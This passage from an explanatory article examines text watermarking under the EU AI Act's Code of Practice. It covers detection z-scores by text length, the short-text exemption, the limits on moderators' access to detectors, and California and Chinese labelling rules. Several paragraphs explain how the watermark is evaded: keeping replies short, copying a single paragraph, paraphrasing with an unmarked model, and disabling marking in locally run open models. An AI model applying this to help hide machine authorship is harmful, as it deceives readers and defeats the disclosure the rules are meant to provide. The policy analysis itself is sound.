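Here g is the number of favored tokens (words or pieces of words), T is the total number of tokens in the text, and γ is the share of tokens expected to be favored by chance. The numerator is the number of favored tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the chance count, so z measures the excess in standard deviations.

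Suppose γ is 0.5 and 60 percent of the tokens in a watermarked text are favored. A 200-token text would then have 120 favored tokens, compared with the 100 expected by chance. The typical variation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1, so z is 20 ÷ 7.1, or 2.8. The table shows how the result depends on length. The last column uses a cut-off at which the detector wrongly flags no more than 1 percent of unmarked texts.

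| Length in tokens | Approximate words | z | Chance that an unmarked text scores as high | Watermarked texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38 | 1.4 | 1 in 10 | 16% |
| 200 | 150 | 2.8 | 1 in 350 | 70% |
| 800 | 600 | 5.7 | 1 in 100 million | Over 99% |

As with Fast-DetectGPT, the score grows with the square root of the length, so a text has to be four times as long to score twice as high.

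### Why the Code exempts short text

Signatories to the Code do not have to watermark text under 200 tokens (about 150 words). Bontcheva and colleagues explain that such text often cannot carry even a basically reliable watermark, and they expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. The detector in the table would miss about five in six watermarked comments at 50 tokens and three in ten at 200 tokens. The Code allows watermarks on text just above the threshold to be less reliable than those on very long text.

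The formula also works for texts shorter than 200 tokens if the watermark is stronger. A watermark that made 70 percent of the tokens favored would reach a z of 2.8 in only 50 tokens. But the harder the software pushes the model toward favored words, the more often it will use a word that doesn't fit as well.

Fact-dense text is probably harder to watermark than most text. A model can choose between "cut" and "reduced", but it can't replace "11 percent" or "Manhattan" with a favored alternative without changing the claim. If names and figures lowered the share of favored tokens from 60 to 55 percent, z at 200 tokens would drop from 2.8 to 1.4, and the text would need 800 tokens to reach 2.8 again.

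Many forum comments fall below the threshold. The toll reply has fewer than ninety words, and the r/politics comments that Wang and colleagues studied averaged 34. The Zurich team's comments would mostly be long enough. Their median length was 226 words, or about 300 tokens, which would give a z-score of about 3.5 under the same assumptions. Anyone who wanted to avoid detection could ask for a 100-word reply or copy only the best paragraph of a longer answer.

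The exemption may also make it harder to identify accounts that post many short AI comments. One 50-token comment gives a z-score of only 1.4, but 16 of them from the same account, 800 tokens in total, give 5.7 when combined. A moderator could combine them only if the provider had watermarked short replies despite the exemption. Some providers may do so, since this kind of watermark starts with the first word, before anyone knows how long the reply will be.

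Editing weakens a watermark too. If someone replaced half the words in a watermarked text with their own, the share of favored words would fall from 60 to about 55 percent, again halving z. Asking a model without a watermark to paraphrase the text could remove nearly all of the original watermark. Signatories must make their marking and detection withstand paraphrasing, character changes and repeated translation, but only as far as technically feasible.

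Even when a comment carries a clear watermark, a forum's moderators may be unable to check it. Providers may restrict the detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, because text watermarks are less reliable than those in other media. The Code's examples of such experts include regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, but not volunteer moderators. Providers may keep this restriction only until more reliable methods become standard. Until then, moderators will have to keep relying on writing style, account history and ordinary detection software.

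### California and China

California's bot disclosure law, which took effect in July 2019, is much narrower than Article 50. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so sell something or influence a vote in an election. An operator who discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines a bot as an automated account with all or nearly all of its posts made without a person, so it doesn't cover someone who pastes in chatbot replies. An undisclosed bot arguing about the congestion toll would break the law only if its operator was trying to influence an election or a sale, and a prosecutor would have to prove intent to deceive, which Article 50 doesn't require.

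China's labeling rules, which took effect on September 1, 2025, cover more people than the EU's. Ordinary users must declare AI-generated content they post, so the rules could reach private commenters, whom the EU exempts. AI services must put visible labels on certain generated content, including text, and hidden labels in the metadata of files. Platforms must check for hidden labels and tell readers when they find one. If there is no hidden label, the platform marks content as possibly AI-generated if the user declared it, or as suspected if the platform detects other signs of AI. But pasted text has no metadata, so a platform must rely on the user's honesty or its own detection, which may publicly label a person's writing as suspected AI.

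### For and against

The European Commission argues in *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) that these duties help people recognize AI and reduce the risk of deception and manipulation. Voluntary disclosure has not achieved this among the American campaigns that Gueorguieva and colleagues studied. In the EU, a campaign must now label any unreviewed AI text it publishes about politics, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to the authorities.

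Watermark detection should also be less likely than other methods to wrongly flag people whose natural style looks machine-made. A person who doesn't know the key should use favored words at about the rate expected by chance, whether they write plainly, formally or in a second language. A provider can therefore set a low false positive rate without first collecting writing from every group that might be wrongly flagged.

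The strongest practical objection is that people who want to deceive can avoid the mark. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that even a model that runs on a laptop can be persuasive, and anyone running such a model can turn off a watermark that works by adjusting its word choices. The Act applies to open-source systems, but the developer's legal duty doesn't prevent other people from turning off the watermark in their own copies. In its comments on an earlier draft of the Code, the human rights organization WITNESS (2026) called for stronger requirements for these open models. It also objected to the draft's privacy protections, because what counts as personal data in signed metadata is disputed.

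The Act requires marking to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as technically feasible. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news media, no existing technical solution meets all four criteria. Partial marking could mislead readers who take the absence of a mark as evidence that a person wrote the text, since the absence of a mark on a short comment is almost no evidence of that.

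Labelling an argument as AI-written barely changes how much it persuades readers. Requiring agents to disclose whom they act for may be more useful, because a reader who learns that a bot is run for a transit authority has a reason to look for what its argument leaves out. The exception for human-reviewed text could also encourage organizations to check their facts, but they might find it cheaper to add a label.

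These duties will probably matter most for newspapers, campaigns and companies that publish under their own names and have money to lose. Anonymous comments are much harder to police. If someone complained about the toll reply, a regulator would have to find out who posted it, show that they were acting professionally, and establish that AI wrote it. The reply is also too short for the Code to require a watermark that could help prove AI wrote it.
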